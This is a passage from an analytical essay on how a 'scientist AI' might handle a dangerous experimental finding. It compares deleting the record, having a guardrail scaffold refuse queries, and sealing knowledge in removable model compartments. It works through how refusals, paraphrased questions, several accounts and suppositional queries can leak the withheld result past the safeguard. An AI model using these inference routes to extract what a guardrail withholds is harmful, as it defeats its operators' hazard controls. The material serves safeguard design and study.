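Removing R1 restores every figure to its earlier value. Setting M to 0.10 by hand gives the right figures for M and for B, which depends only on M. But the system still has to account for the positive result, and if M probably didn't cause it, contamination probably did. The system therefore gives a 90 per cent probability that a kit was contaminated, when it very likely wasn't. A scientist who relied on that figure would throw away good kits, and an outsider who noticed it could guess that the test had come out positive. The change also wouldn't last, because the next training run on the same dataset would move M back towards 0.67.

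Summing M out stops users from asking about M but doesn't remove the finding. The answer for B is still 0.54, about six times what it was before the test. Summing M out makes sense for a narrow system in which M affects nothing that users can ask about, though a mechanism that affects nothing else is unlikely to be much of a hazard.

Machine learning researchers usually use "forgetting" to mean an unwanted loss of earlier knowledge. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines it as a learner's loss of predictive information, which shows up as inconsistency in its predictions about future experience, and finds that Bayesian learners can adapt to new data without it. By that definition, a scientist AI that approximated its posterior well wouldn't lose a dangerous finding as it learned other things, so anyone who wanted the finding gone would have to remove it deliberately.

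Removing the evidence is the best of the three options for a dangerous result. It requires no invented figure, it leaves no false explanation behind, and an auditor can compare the outcome with a Predictor that never had the record. It also fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty, under which the prior, the model class and the data determine the Predictor's answers, regardless of how those answers affect the world. A Predictor trained without R1 is still honest, but about a smaller dataset. If the operators set M to 0.10 by hand because of what users might do with 0.67, the Predictor gives the same false answer to users and to the guardrail.

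Deleting a result can't lower the system's probability for a claim below what it would have been without that result. If the system already gave M a probability of 0.95 before the test, deleting R1 only returns it to 0.95. Operators can then have the scaffold abstain when somebody asks about M, which protects the finding just as well as lowering the probability by hand, without putting a falsehood into the world model.

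## Keeping the result and restricting queries

Operators willing to let the scaffold abstain may not need to delete anything. They can keep R1 in the dataset, train on it as usual, and control which answers the system releases. M then stays at 0.67 in the world model, but users who ask about it get no prediction.

Restricting queries has some practical advantages over deletion. Changing the scaffold is much quicker than retraining the Predictor, and the operators can undo it. If an outbreak made M relevant, they could give the finding to the people fighting the outbreak that same day. They can also answer one person and refuse another, which is impossible with a deleted record. And the guardrail can still use the finding when it estimates harm.

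Restricting queries is also the option closest to the Scientist AI design. It leaves the data alone, whereas deleting results is hard to reconcile with the design's conditions on data. Bengio and colleagues want any concern for consequences to affect only the scaffold, where auditors can check the criteria, and not the Predictor's training. They never intended to release the Predictor's raw answers, because that "could lead to misuse".

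The drawback of restricting queries is that the finding stays in the weights, so the restriction has to work on every query for as long as M is dangerous.

### How the scaffold decides to abstain

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues only outlined the check. A second instance of the AI would assess each prediction, and the system would withhold any that would influence the world in unacceptable ways, for example by swaying an election. The 2026 paper states the check as an exact rule.

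The designers write down a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. For M, it might be "somebody uses this mechanism to cause an outbreak within ten years". A user then asks whether M works, and the Predictor returns q = 0.67. The scaffold first checks that the Predictor would still answer 0.67 if people had heard that answer. This check matters for a share price forecast, because the price can move when traders read it, but announcing a probability for M doesn't change whether M works.

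Next, the scaffold gets two more probabilities from the Predictor. One is the probability of H if the system releases 0.67, and the other is the probability of H if the system returns the symbol "noprediction", with the rest of the deployment unchanged. It converts both to log-odds and subtracts:

Δrel = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, noprediction))

Here logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The context c usually includes the context of the user's query and can also include earlier queries. If Δrel is at least a threshold α, the system returns noprediction; otherwise it releases q.

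For example, H might have a probability of 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.003 if it answers. The log-odds are −6.91 and −5.81, so Δrel is 1.10, meaning that answering triples the odds of H. If α is 0.5, the system releases only answers that multiply the odds by less than about 1.65, so it withholds this one.

Because the rule compares odds, it is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. An answer that raised the probability of H from 0.30 to 0.31 would add five times as much probability as the answer about M, but Δrel would be only 0.05, so the system would release it. To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a fixed minimum with that minimum, which designers have to choose carefully. If they chose 0.01, both 0.001 and 0.003 would become 0.01, Δrel would be zero, and the system would answer.

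Under this rule the system releases either the Predictor's own number or no number. According to the summary of Bengio's 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) That description fits this rule too, although Bengio's point was that a trained system may fail to report some things it could deduce. Users therefore can't rely on an answer of "unknown", but with enough data and computing power they can rely on a confident "true" or "false".

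The sentence is also consistent with the abstention rule, provided that users can tell when the scaffold is refusing to answer. If the scaffold returned "unknown" or 0.5 for M, it would misreport a posterior of 0.67.

### What a refusal reveals

Users can draw conclusions from a refusal. Imagine first a system that somehow knows whether M works and refuses to answer only if it does. A single refusal then proves that M works. If the system always refuses when M works and also refuses in 20 per cent of the cases where M doesn't, a user who started at 0.10 moves to

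P(M | refusal) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.36

If the system refuses whether or not M works, the user stays at 0.10. Some other refusal rates give these figures:

| Refusals when M doesn't work | M after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

If the system refuses in 5 per cent of the cases where M doesn't work, a refusal is slightly stronger evidence for M than R1 was, and R1 raised the probability that M works to 0.67. To keep the user's estimate at or below 0.15, the system would have to refuse in at least 63 per cent of the cases where M doesn't work.

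A real scaffold can't directly determine whether M works. It has only the Predictor's answer, which depends on the test result. If outsiders know that the laboratory ran the test, and the scaffold refuses exactly when the test was positive, a refusal reveals as much as publishing R1 would. It puts the probability that M works at 0.67. If the scaffold also refuses in 20 per cent of the negative cases, a refusal puts that probability at 0.30.

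A change in the model's answers over time can be just as revealing. Someone who asked about M in March and got a probability of 0.10, then got a refusal after the next training run, can guess what the model learned in between.

A scaffold that refuses at random also has to give the same response whenever a question is repeated or paraphrased. If it made a fresh random choice each time, a user could ask repeatedly and learn from the refusals. Three refusals in a row are certain if M works and have a probability of only 0.008 if it doesn't, so they would raise the probability that M works to 0.93.

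Whistleblowers have a similar problem. If an auditor inspects a company because an employee reported it, the inspection can make the company suspect that somebody talked. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) considered companies that can see which inspections the auditor makes. Their privacy standard allows a single report to change the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most δ. The auditor can meet this standard by randomising, sometimes ignoring a report and sometimes inspecting without one. They proved that this approach can never outperform uniformly random inspections by more than δ.

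Applying the same standard to M would allow very little selective refusal. If the system always refuses when M works, it must refuse with a probability of at least 1 − δ when M doesn't work. With δ at 0.05, that probability is at least 95 per cent, so the operators might as well refuse every time.

The abstention rule can also make the leak worse, because it compares answering with refusing, and a revealing refusal can make a dangerous answer look acceptable. Suppose the probability of H is 0.001 if users learn nothing, 0.003 after a refusal that hints at M, and 0.004 after an answer. The answer's Δrel is only 0.29 compared with the refusal, so the system releases it. Compared with users learning nothing, it would be 1.39.

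Bengio and colleagues say that the rule assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that other cases need separate analysis. Their measure of risk for the whole deployment avoids the problem of refusals revealing information, because it compares the guarded system with one that abstains on every query, whose refusals reveal nothing. But the scaffold uses the per-query rule to decide whether to answer.

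### Deciding without looking at the secret

Database researchers studied how refusing a query can reveal a secret long before anyone proposed a scientist AI. For example, a company's database program might answer questions about the highest salary in a group but be meant to keep individual salaries secret. An analyst asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carol and gets 90,000, then asks for the highest among Ann and Ben. If that is also 90,000, the answer doesn't reveal what any one person earns. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that Carol earns 90,000, so the program refuses. But since the program refuses only in that case, the refusal also reveals Carol's salary.

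As a remedy, *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes basing the decision on information the analyst already has. Course slides from UT Austin call an auditor, the program that decides whether to answer, simulatable if a simulator could reproduce its decisions. The simulator is a program that receives the past questions, the past answers and the new question, but never the data. In the salary example, a simulatable auditor would find that the second answer could expose Carol for some salaries consistent with the first answer, so it would refuse whatever the real salaries were. This protects Carol, but the analyst also loses answers that would have been harmless.

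The journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013). *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed an auditing method that avoids this leak for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other summary figures. Questions in ordinary language are much less structured than these queries.

The abstention rule isn't simulatable by this definition, because Δrel depends on q, which depends on R1. The scaffold withholds q at 0.67, but if the test had been negative, q would have been about 0.012 and the scaffold would probably have released it.

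Engineers could repair this by applying the rule to every answer that an outsider would consider possible. They would train a second Predictor on public data alone, and it would give M a probability of 0.10. If the test's error rates are public, that Predictor can also calculate that the full system's probability for M must now be either 0.67 or 0.012. The scaffold would refuse if either answer were too dangerous to release. Anyone with the public data could have reached the same decision, so the refusal reveals nothing about R1.

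The repair requires a second training run and, like the screening of experiments, can miss mechanisms that seemed almost impossible beforehand. When a surprising result comes in, the operators must then choose between allowing a dangerous answer and refusing in a way that reveals information about the result.

### What honesty rules out

A related field, controlled query evaluation, studies how a database can answer logical questions without letting users infer protected facts from everything they already know. A program called a censor checks the correct answer to each query and, if necessary, replaces it with a refusal or a lie.

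Both methods have drawbacks. A censor that refuses must sometimes hide an answer that wouldn't have revealed the secret, for the same reason as in the salary example. A censor that lies has to keep its lies consistent. Suppose A and B are both secrets, and only A is true. A user asks whether at least one of them is true and gets a truthful "yes". The user then asks about each separately and gets "no" both times, which is a lie about A. The three answers contradict one another, so the user knows that one of them is a lie. To avoid this, the censor must also protect "A or B" and every other such combination of secrets.

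A censor that mixes refusals and lies can answer more questions than one that uses only refusals or only lies. Database theorists have proved that such a mixture can be secure even when users know what the censor protects.

The operators of a scientist AI can't use lies, either alone or mixed with refusals, so they can only refuse queries. They want to hide M if it works, but would be happy for everyone to know if it doesn't. A lying database could answer "no" in both cases, but an honest system has to refuse in both to avoid revealing the answer, so users lose the reassurance of a negative result. A lie about M would be hard to maintain anyway, because the scaffold would also have to falsify the probability of every event that depends on M.

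The operators could try to keep secret what the scaffold protects, so that users wouldn't know what a refusal meant. But Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold's criteria to be explicit and audited, so at least the auditors would know them. Users could also work out a good deal by noticing which questions are refused.

### What the refused class must include

Refusing a whole class of questions works only if the class is complete. In the earlier example with the outbreak B, R1 raised the probability of B from 0.089 to 0.54. If the scaffold refuses to discuss M but still answers questions about B, anyone who knows that B has a probability of 0.80 if M works and 0.01 if it doesn't can solve

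0.54 = 0.80m + 0.01(1 − m)

and get m ≈ 0.67. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* addresses the same difficulty in databases, where protecting only the sensitive records can expose them through their connections with the rest. It adopts a standard called full deniability, under which the answers must give away no information about the sensitive data. Weaker standards only prevent a user from reconstructing the data exactly. That wouldn't be much use for M, since somebody who could narrow its probability to between 0.6 and 0.7 would have learned nearly everything.

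The restricted class should also include questions about the system itself. In the 2026 design, a user can ask whether a claim's posterior probability is below one half. The query language also covers statements about what the deployed system would return for a given query, including whether it would return noprediction. A scaffold that blocked questions about whether M works but answered these questions would reveal the finding.

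The explanations need checking as well as the numbers. The 2025 proposal lets users ask for a detailed justification of each argument, and if an answer on a harmless subject relies partly on M, the justification could reveal M.

### Harmless answers that combine

The Predictor is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety feature because it makes it harder for a Predictor to carry out a strategy across many queries. But without a record of earlier queries, the Predictor also can't detect when a user is piecing together a dangerous result from separate answers. The scaffold has to store the query history and supply it as part of the context c.

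Small effects can accumulate. Ten answers with a Δrel of 0.2 each would all be allowed under a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects on the log-odds simply added up, they would multiply the odds of H by 7.4 and raise its probability from 0.001 to about 0.007.

Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on the extra risk from the whole deployment. The per-query rule doesn't guarantee that the system stays within this limit, so they say designers must check or assume that it does. For a deployment of fixed length, designers could divide the limit among the answers. For example, a limit of 1 spread over 100 answers would allow each to add 0.01. Alternatively, the scaffold could keep a running total of the risk so far. Either way, designers first have to establish how the effects of separate answers combine. Bengio and colleagues leave the details of resetting or accumulating the total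 to future work.

Five facts might be useless separately and dangerous together. If the scaffold kept no history of a user's queries, it would release all five. With a history, it might release four and refuse the fifth, whichever one the user asked for last. The user would then have four facts and good reason to think the missing one mattered. A more cautious scaffold would refuse earlier, when the questions only might be part of a dangerous plan, and so would refuse more people who had no such plan.

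The log should include the queries that the scaffold refused. The UT Austin slides say the obvious problem with older auditing methods is that they ignore denied queries, and a subtler problem is that denials leak information.

A log for each account can miss a series of questions spread across several accounts. Identity checks can stop one person from opening five accounts, but five people could still ask one question each and share the answers. The scaffold could pool everyone's questions instead, but it would then refuse some users because of what strangers had asked, and those refusals could reveal what the strangers were interested in. A malicious user could also use up a shared risk budget so that everyone else got refusals.

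### Questions that suppose M is true

A user can put "M works" in the context x of a query and ask what would follow. On that supposition, the system would give B a probability of 0.80 both before and after R1, because R1 bears on B only through M. Queries like this don't reveal whether M works, but they may give somebody who already believes in M, or is willing to gamble on it, a good idea of what M could do and what might stop it. People trying to defend against M would want to ask the same questions.

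Banning all suppositional queries isn't practical, because the guardrail itself needs them to estimate what would happen if the system released an answer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also suggested using them to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, by making predictions in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The scaffold therefore has to assess each suppositional query by the harm its answer could do.

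That judgement can leak R1 even when the answer can't. For example, a detailed answer about the consequences of M might raise the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.004 if M works, and leave it at 0.001 if M doesn't. If the probability that M works is 0.10, releasing the answer would put H at 0.0013, a Δrel of 0.26, and the system would answer. If that probability is 0.67, releasing the answer would put H at 0.003, a Δrel of 1.10, and the system would refuse. The answer is the same in both cases and doesn't reveal R1, but the system refuses only after the positive test.

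Engineers also have to decide how a user's supposition enters the harm estimate. If the scaffold copies "M works" into c as a fact, Δrel becomes 1.39, which errs on the side of caution. If it copies in "M doesn't work" as a fact, Δrel falls to zero, whether or not M works. The scaffold should instead record in c only that a user asked a question with that supposition. It can do this with a communication act, which the design already includes. Bengio and colleagues expect communication acts to give some protection against prompt injection, in which text supplied to an AI system is disguised as instructions, but their arguments don't cover adversarial queries.

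### The cost to honest users

Refusing by class keeps the refusals from revealing R1, but it also withholds many harmless answers. Suppose a class contains 200 mechanisms, each with a 0.10 probability of working, so that about 20 work. If a scaffold refused to discuss only those 20, its refusals would identify all of them. Refusing to discuss all 200 prevents this but withholds about 180 harmless answers. Many of the people who want those answers will be researchers in the field, including the ones working on defences.

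Identity checks can recover part of this loss. If the scaffold answers vetted researchers and refuses everyone else regardless of what the answer would be, a refusal depends only on who is asking and reveals nothing about M. The operators must then trust the vetted researchers to keep what they learn secret, in addition to relying on the software.

If the operators add a class of queries to the restricted list a week after a test, users can guess how the test came out. It's better to define the classes by subject before the experiments begin, and to accept that they will be too broad.

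Narrowing a class later by removing the mechanisms that turn out not to work would reveal which ones probably do. Suppose the laboratory tests all 200 mechanisms with a test like the one for M, and the operators release every negative result. About 27 mechanisms would remain on the list, of which about 18 work. Anyone who read the shortened list could then give each remaining mechanism a 0.67 probability of working, just as if the laboratory had published its positive results.

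## Storing the result in a separable part of the model

A laboratory with 200 suspect mechanisms wouldn't have to refuse questions about all of them if the model that answered the public had never learned from the hazardous tests. Before training, operators can choose a set of weights, called the compartment, and let only those weights learn from the hazardous tests. The rest of the model, called the open part, learns only from ordinary data. The open part returns 0.10 for M whether R1 was positive or negative, so its answer reveals nothing about R1. Its users lose only the information that the hazardous tests would have added.

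The operators can keep the compartment on a separate machine and load it for vetted researchers or for people fighting an outbreak. A thief who copies the open part doesn't get the finding. If the operators decide that nobody should have the finding, they can delete the compartment, and the open part will work as before without retraining.

All of this requires that the open part's weights never depended on R1. Ordinary training spreads a finding across weights that are also used for other things, so the operators have to choose the compartment before training on R1. Like deletion, a compartment doesn't protect against dangerous information that ordinary data already contain, so the scaffold may still have to withhold some of the open part's answers.

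### Cutting the flow of evidence

Statisticians have a version of this idea, the cut posterior. Suppose a model has some shared quantities s, which many questions use, and some sealed quantities z, which only hazardous questions use. Ordinary data O bear on s, while hazardous results X bear on both. If O says nothing more about z once s is known, ordinary Bayesian updating gives the joint posterior

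P(s, z | O, X) = P(z | s, X) × P(s | O, X)

and the cut posterior changes only the last factor:

P_cut(s, z) = P(z | s, X) × P(s | O)

The model learns the shared quantities from ordinary data alone. It then learns the sealed quantities separately for each possible value of the shared ones.

Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, set out what the cut leaves out. Under ordinary updating,

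P(s | O, X) ∝ P(s | O) × P(X | s)

The cut drops the factor P(X | s), called the feedback, which measures how well each value s of the shared quantities predicts the hazardous results X.

Statisticians mostly use the cut to keep an unreliable model from distorting a more reliable one. Drug researchers, for example, usually understand how the body processes a drug better than they understand the drug's effects. They can fit the model of processing on its own data, so that mistakes in the model of effects don't distort it. Standard statistical software has a "cut" function for this. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) credits the definition of the cut to Liu and colleagues (2009) and Plummer (2015).

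Jacob and colleagues point out that when every part of a model is correct, ordinary updating is the best way to learn about all of it. When a part is wrong, cutting it off from the rest sometimes gives better predictions. The operators of a scientist AI would be cutting off a result because it is correct and dangerous, so they should expect to lose information without getting better predictions. More data won't necessarily make up for the loss, because the cut and ordinary posteriors can converge to different values, according to *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*.

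*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) describes a way to weaken a module's influence without removing it. That makes sense for a module of doubtful quality, but if the module holds a dangerous result, the weakened feedback still leaks information about it to the rest of the model.

### A theory shared by a hazard and a therapy

Let T be a biological theory with a probability of 0.25 given ordinary data. A proposed therapy has an 80 per cent chance of working if T is true and a 10 per cent chance if it's false. A second hazardous mechanism, K, has a 50 per cent chance of working if T is true and cannot work otherwise. A laboratory runs a test on K that comes out positive 92 per cent of the time if K works and 4 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The result, R2, is positive.

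The probability of a positive result was 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48 if T is true, and 0.04 if T is false. The likelihood ratio for T is therefore 12, which raises the odds on T from 1:3 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80.

| How the model uses R2 | T is true | K works | The therapy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the open part) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary updating | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
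| Cut posterior | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The cut posterior would serve vetted researchers badly. Given R2, the probability that K works is 0.96 if T is true, but the cut keeps the probability of T at 0.25, so the overall probability that K works is only 0.24. Someone planning a defence would mistake a probable threat for an unlikely one. The cut also conflicts with the Scientist AI's definition of honesty, because no dataset produces this combination of answers. With R2 in the data, the probability of T would be 0.80, and without R2, the probability that K works would be 0.125.

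It seems better to give the system two ordinary posteriors, each reflecting its own dataset without distortion. The open part approximates the posterior given the ordinary data, and loading the compartment changes this to the posterior given all the data.

The two versions then give different probabilities for T, 0.25 from the open part and 0.80 from the sealed part. Anyone who can query both can convert these to odds of 1/3 and 4, then divide the second by the first to get 12, the likelihood ratio of the sealed result. If the test's design is public, they can also tell that the result was positive, because a negative result would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.54.

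The user doesn't need to ask about T or K. Suppose the operators let a drug company use the sealed version, but only for questions about the therapy. The company sees 0.66 where the public sees 0.28, and can work out from this that the sealed version puts T at 0.80. Outsiders may also notice if the company starts spending heavily on a therapy that the open part rates poorly.

Operators could remove the contradiction by raising T to 0.80 in the open part and withholding only R2. This would give the therapy the correct figure, but it would also raise K from 0.125 to 0.40. K would rise even without R2 if a trial settled that the therapy works. The trial would be evidence for T with a likelihood ratio of 8, raising T to 0.73 and K to 0.36.

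The guardrail poses a similar choice. If it uses the compartment to screen the open part's answers, its refusals can leak R2. If it uses only the open part, it estimates harm as though K had a probability of 0.125.

### Building a compartment into a neural network

A neural network has no built-in places for s and z, so engineers have to create them during training. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and uses these effects, called gradients, to adjust the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of the gradients so that text on a chosen topic adjusted mainly a chosen region of the network, which they could later delete.

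Their largest model had 0.7 billion parameters, or weights. They took 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them into 80 units in each of its first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's prediction error, or loss, more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69).

A little retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model on two hazardous examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This means the model typically gave the correct next word about 17 per cent less probability than before in biology, and 3 per cent less elsewhere. The method had isolated some of the knowledge, but the model was still far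 from ignorant of the biology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, got a much cleaner separation with a variant called selective gradient masking. The team, which included researchers at the AI company Anthropic, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and set aside a compartment for biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, the compartment consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training on biology articles changed only the compartment. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the compartment off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles.

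They reported the effects as a compute penalty, the share of its training compute that an ordinary model could have gone without and still matched the model they were testing. After they removed the compartment, the penalty was 99 per cent on biology, so the model was no better at biology than an ordinary one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The penalty was 38 per cent on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and 5 per cent on general knowledge.

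*FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI, learns in the same order as the cut posterior. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text and froze it, then trained seven add-on modules, or experts, each on its own collection of text, such as news, mathematics or computer code. The combined system has 37 billion parameters and a router that sends each piece of text to the most suitable experts.

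Because the public model never changes, removing an expert also removes the influence of its data. An optional step weakens this guarantee by tuning the router on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private ones. Operators who want exact removal would need to skip this step.

Removing the news expert lowered the system's scores for writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. But removing a part of the model takes away only what the rest cannot supply. The public model, which had no news collection, already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the system with all its experts. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full system scored 48.5.

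Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to create compartments in three models that had already learned the hazardous material. They added eight experts to every layer and trained each model to move its knowledge of a hazardous subject into the new experts. In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, removing these experts cut the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

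They also had to scrub the original weights with an unlearning method. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts alone lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while scrubbing the weights as well lowered it to 29.6. So the new experts contained enough to restore the knowledge, but the old weights still contained a good deal of it. This is good evidence for choosing the compartment before the model learns the result.

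*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't use a separate compartment. The model learns to give hazardous answers only after a reserved marker, which the operator's software can insert but users cannot. The knowledge stays in the shared weights, so this is another way of restricting queries, and it wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights and could insert the marker.

### How tight to make the seal

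Sealing the compartment tightly can prevent it from learning its subject properly. In the Wikipedia model, the penalty on biology was already 85 per cent before Shilov and colleagues removed the compartment, so vetted researchers given the full model would have had a model that was poor at biology. When the team enlarged the compartment and let biology articles adjust some of the shared weights, the penalty fell to 30 per cent with the compartment in place, but removing it then raised the penalty only to 88 per cent.

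In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Operators can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The researchers chose a partial separation from the start, in which training on text from a restricted subject also adjusted the shared weights half of the time, much as weakened feedback would in the statistical version.

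This worked well for whole subjects. The model did almost as well on general text as a model trained normally, and about as badly on a removed subject as one never trained on it. Removal worked better in larger models, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

Errors matter more with a single result. If training used the record of R1 three times, and each use had a 50 per cent chance of adjusting the shared weights, the chance of at least one adjustment would be 88 per cent. For R1, freezing the open part before any hazardous training seems safer.

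Freezing also has a drawback, because the shared weights can't improve with the private data. In a smaller experiment with four collections of text, Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with a similar model trained on all four together. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across a range of tests. The unrestricted model averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, which was enough for it to use all the data.

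Operators also have to guard the compartment, because it puts the most sensitive material in a smaller file that is easier to secure but more useful to steal. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. The mathematics expert on its own nearly reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents, compared with 0.7 per cent for the combined system and 0.1 per cent for a public model not trained on them.

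### Hazardous records that nobody labels

Someone has to label the hazardous records before training, and will miss some. An administrator might route R1 to the compartment but overlook the notebook entry and the draft paper. In FlexOlmo, an overlooked record would be in the public model's training data, and removing the experts would not undo its effect.

Gradient routing handles unlabelled text better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled text first trains the compartment to predict a subject. When unlabelled text on that subject appears later, the compartment already predicts much of it, so the shared weights have less error to correct. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect in DEMix, an older design that keeps its modules separate during training.

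One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and isolated the stories that mentioned trees or forests. When every such story was labelled, filtering them out before training gave the most durable removal. When some were missed, gradient routing did better than filtering. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

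Shilov and colleagues measured the leak by training a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish. They tried to isolate the Spanish, leaving a fifth of it unlabelled. The open part of the model learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7 per cent. In tests on models from 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less.

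Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data. After they removed the separable part, their model predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 85 per cent for a model trained with the labelled half filtered out. A good part of predicting a virology paper is predicting English, so the model may have kept less knowledge of the restricted subjects than the 60 per cent figure suggests.

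All of these subjects came with a great deal of text, whereas M might appear in four or five records. That may be too few for a compartment to become good at predicting anything, which it must do for absorption to work. Roland and colleagues mention concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts, though at only one model size. Operators could give M's whole field a compartment, which would make stray records more likely to end up there but would also seal off a lot of harmless science.

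### Narrow models

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested distilling narrow systems from the general one, which means training new models to imitate its answers. The operators could distil a separate model for each customer, covering only the subjects that customer needs, and keep the general model to themselves. A model for battery research would contain nothing about M because nobody had asked the general model about M during distillation. The operators would only have to list the subjects they wanted to include, rather than every hazard in advance.

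If operators distilled a narrow model of the therapy from the sealed version, the model would return 0.66, and its users could infer T as easily as the drug company could. Operators can avoid this by distilling from the open part, so that the narrow model returns 0.28.

### Which findings separate cleanly

The feedback factor, P(X | s), shows whether sealing a hazardous result affects ordinary users. If the result is equally probable under every value of the shared quantities, the factor cancels out. The open and sealed versions then assign the same probabilities to those quantities, and ordinary users lose nothing when the result is sealed. For R2 the factor was 0.48 if T was true and 0.04 if it was false. If K had been equally likely to work with or without T, the two figures would have been equal, the probability of T would have stayed at 0.25 in both versions, and the therapy would have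 been unaffected.

Operators can make this calculation for each possible outcome before they run an experiment, so they can choose the compartment in time. The calculation depends on the model already linking T to K. Otherwise, the operators will discover the link only after the result is in.

M is close to the good case if R1 is relevant only to M and its consequences. When R1 is sealed, the open part of the model badly underestimates the outbreak B, but the operators would want to protect that question anyway.

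The experiments with neural networks suggest that hazards are often less isolated than this. In the Wikipedia model, removing biology harmed medicine and chemistry far more than history. When Jin and colleagues' models lost hazardous biology, they also lost marks on a broad test of general knowledge. Biology and health made up 15 per cent of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the lost marks. Roland and colleagues concede that where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

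For a finding like R2, a compartment protects K but holds back the therapy. The open part will keep rating the therapy at 0.28 until ordinary evidence for T appears, and patients may wait years for a treatment that the sealed version rates at 0.66.

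## Keeping the result in full use

If the operators use R2 like any other result, patients no longer have to wait for ordinary evidence about T. After the next training run, every user sees the therapy rated at 0.66. The ordinary guardrail still applies, but the operators don't delete anything, restrict any subjects or build any compartments, so hazardous results affect every answer and every estimate of harm.

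### Good's theorem

In 1947, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the principle of total evidence, that people should base their probabilities on all the evidence they have. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, justifies it with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

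Suppose an AI agent that runs an automated laboratory proposes a procedure, and somebody has to approve or block it. The procedure brings a benefit of 5 units. If M works, the procedure also has a 0.15 probability of causing an accident that does 100 units of harm. If M doesn't work, the accident can't happen. Blocking the procedure is worth 0 either way.

With M at 0.10, the accident has a probability of 0.015, so approval is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 units on average. If the decision-maker sees the test of M first, a positive result raises the probability of the accident to 0.10 and lowers the value of approval to −5, so the decision-maker blocks the procedure and gets 0. After a negative result, the probability of the accident is 0.0017 and approval is worth 4.83. A negative result has a probability of 0.865, so seeing the test first is worth 0.865 × 4.83 ≈ 4.18 units on average, compared with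 3.5 for deciding without it.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the general proof. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given result e. The two options are then worth

Decide now: max_a Σ_e P(e) × EU(a | e)

Look first: Σ_e P(e) × max_a EU(a | e)

Someone who decides before seeing a result has to pick one act for all the possible results, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each. Looking first can't be worth less, because the decision-maker could still pick the same act every time, and it is worth more if some possible result would make a different act better. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence, so even a blurred instrument reading is worth having if it's free.

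The same reasoning counts against deletion. If the operators delete R1, the decision-maker will again approve a procedure that loses 5 units on average, given the full evidence.

### When other people can use the evidence

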